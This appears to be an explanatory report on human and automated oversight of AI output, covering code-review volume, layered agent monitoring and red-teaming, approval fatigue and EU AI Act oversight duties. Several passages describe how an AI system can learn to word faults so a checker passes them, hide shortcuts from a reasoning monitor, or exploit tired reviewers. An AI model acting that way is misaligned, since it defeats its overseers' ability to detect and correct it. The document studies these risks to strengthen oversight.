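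The system rarely pointed out that a reviewer had misunderstood the paper. The researchers wouldn't tolerate invented evidence, so the system had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it. This strict threshold probably let more real problems through. The update rates also don't show how many of the 2,692 reviews that the model judged good enough were actually vague.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

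AI already produces much of the work under review in software, unlike at conferences, where people write most of the papers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging.

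Developers roughly reached the target after ten months. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

| | Before the rise in output | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
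| Share that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. If the percentages start from the same baseline as the volume, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on around three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

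A silent approval can mean that the reviewer read the change and had nothing to add, perhaps because an automated reviewer had already made the same points, or that nobody really looked. He et al. can't distinguish these cases, but they checked for signs of damage. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

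Those results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. They are weaker evidence about faults that review missed, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices that it is bad, and some faults surface months later or only make the code harder to maintain. Automated review may have replaced the lost human checks, or those checks may never have caught much. Checking a random sample of the changes that no person had reviewed would help show which is true. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer examine.

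The pattern extends beyond one company, though it is weaker elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined 2,135 public code repositories related to AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and typically 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally, so it seems to come from a few very productive people. Among a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

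Automated reviewers also give people something new to check. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 89% verify AI comments on changes they are reviewing. It found no evidence that using AI for review removes the difficulty of keeping up with the volume of reviews.

### Monitoring AI agents

Developers of the most capable models also screen what their own agents do. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with activation probes, which read a model's internal activity. The probes are followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and finally human responders who can intervene before an incident grows. OpenAI now applies monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable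 as GPT-6 Astra.

An invented example shows why layers are attractive. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are serious misconduct, and every layer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. If each layer examines only what the previous layer flagged, and the layers' errors are independent, people would receive the following flagged actions.

| Layers before a person looks | Misconduct flagged, out of 10 | False alarms |
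|---|---|---|
| One | 9.0 | About 10,000 |
| Two | 8.1 | About 100 |
| Three | 7.3 | About 1 |

Each layer cuts the false alarms a hundredfold and loses another tenth of the real problems. Responders who saw only the last queue would find nearly every alert correct and might conclude that the system worked almost perfectly, although it missed more than a quarter of the misconduct. The total doesn't show where the losses occur, so a developer has to sample what each layer discarded. Correlated errors would change both columns, since a layer may flag the same harmless action as the layer before it.

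OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. It also uses red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise, run from outside the company, that found several new weaknesses in the system as it stood in July 2026.

### When the system under review learns from the checker

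An AI system can adapt to the screen that checks it, unlike the documents in a lawsuit. Developers often train a model by rewarding outputs that pass an automatic check. This training changes the mix of faults in the model's outputs, so the sensitivity they measured beforehand describes the old mix.

In the laboratory's earlier batch, the screen flagged 160 of 200 faulty sections and missed 40. Suppose the laboratory now trains its agent to avoid flags, and the screen flags only 16 faulty sections in the next batch of the same size. If the agent stopped making the other 144 errors, 56 faulty sections remain, the screen flags 29% of them, and the reports are much better than before. If the agent instead stopped making only half of those 144 errors and learned to word the other half so that they pass, 128 faulty sections remain and the screen flags 12.5% of them.

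The flags look identical in the two cases. A laboratory that still relied on the old sensitivity of 80% would take 16 caught faults to mean four misses, when the true number is 40 in one case and 112 in the other. The laboratory can tell the cases apart only by reading some of the cleared sections. A fresh audit sample of 1,500 would contain on average about three faulty sections in the first case and about nine in the second.

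A penalty on a model's written reasoning could have the same effect as the agent's careful wording. Suppose a monitor reads the reasoning and catches every shortcut mentioned there, but no others. Before training, the model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90. The developer then penalises any mention of a shortcut, and on the same tasks the model takes 60 and mentions 40. The monitor now raises fewer than half as many flags, but its sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 67% and the number of hidden shortcuts has doubled from 10 to 20.

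A developer who wants to keep such a monitor useful therefore has a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's account also treats monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they do as a separate problem. A laboratory can still use a checker to correct faults, but it needs at least one check that plays no part in training and whose verdicts never reach the agent. The NeurIPS test shows that an agent can get around a checker without any training, after three rounds of feedback.

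Human approval can become a training signal too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve plans quickly, developers treat the approvals as evidence of success, and training then favours confident, easily skimmed summaries that make careless approval even easier. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure it. The loop could arise without anyone intending harm, as long as approvals are treated as proof of good work. A laboratory that trains a model on the flags its scientist dismissed would run the same risk.

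### Approval fatigue and oversight by exception

Many agents ask a person for permission before each risky step. Approval fatigue occurs when these requests become so frequent that people stop reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity name it as a core vulnerability of this kind of oversight. The document also cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire a reviewer out or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless summary.

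*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a reviewer for approval more often can be less safe. It describes two hypothetical guards for a coding agent. The first requests approval for five actions, and the reviewer reads each request carefully. The second has already sent hundreds of requests when a malicious action comes up, and the reviewer approves it out of habit.

Whether it is better to ask a reviewer about a few actions or about all of them depends on how well the first guard chooses the few. Suppose the guard includes a harmful action among its requests 80% of the time, and a fresh reviewer recognises 90% of those. Together they stop 72%. Asking about everything is better only if the reviewer would still recognise more than 72% of harmful actions after hundreds of routine approvals. The experiments on complacency and rare targets make that doubtful for most people. But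 if the guard included only 40% of harmful actions, it and the reviewer would stop only 36%, and a tired reviewer asked about everything could easily do better.

This is the case for oversight by exception, in which people handle only the decisions that need them. Mitchell and colleagues support a version in which developers specify what an agent may do without approval, check mechanically whatever needs no judgement, and present related actions as one batch. Checklist review of a finished report is close to this batching.

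The main objection to this kind of triage is that people who seldom have to intervene lose track of what the system is doing and eventually lose the skill to judge it, so they are least prepared for the rare case that reaches them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Much of the evidence that it applies to AI agents comes from self-reports and studies of simpler tools, and people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts on its own and people are expected to authorise what it does.

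Their remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and planted errors, with a break or retraining for anyone who misses them. They also suggest tracking whether people approve faster or disagree less over time, but warn that this is workplace surveillance and that staff may change their behavior just to score well. They propose that the person who approves an output shouldn't benefit from its approval. The software company's target rewarded approval instead, because it counted merged changes and gave no credit for careful review.

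Having people review only what the model flags is safer for documents than for live agents. A laboratory can withdraw a report if a later audit finds an invented result that the screen missed, but a later audit can't stop an agent from deleting a database. Irreversible actions should therefore need human approval even when the model doesn't flag them, and keeping the list of such actions short helps people read each request.

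### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, disregard, override or reverse them, and intervene. They must also be able to remain alert to automation bias. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, writes that most global companies will have to comply by December 2027, and complains that nobody says exactly how to do it or who the overseer should be.

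The Act probably wouldn't cover the laboratory's internal research report, but a company might well use checklist review to oversee a high-risk system. The overseer could override any flag but not a clearance she never saw, so in practice she could use her legal powers only on the items the model passed to her. Giving her access to everything would fit the Act's wording better, but it would change little if she had no time or reason to open the rest.

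Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard on its own. In the flight-simulator experiments, learning about it didn't reduce the number of unannounced events that students missed. To show that its oversight is effective, a company would do better to record how many cleared items its overseers read, how they chose them, and what they found.
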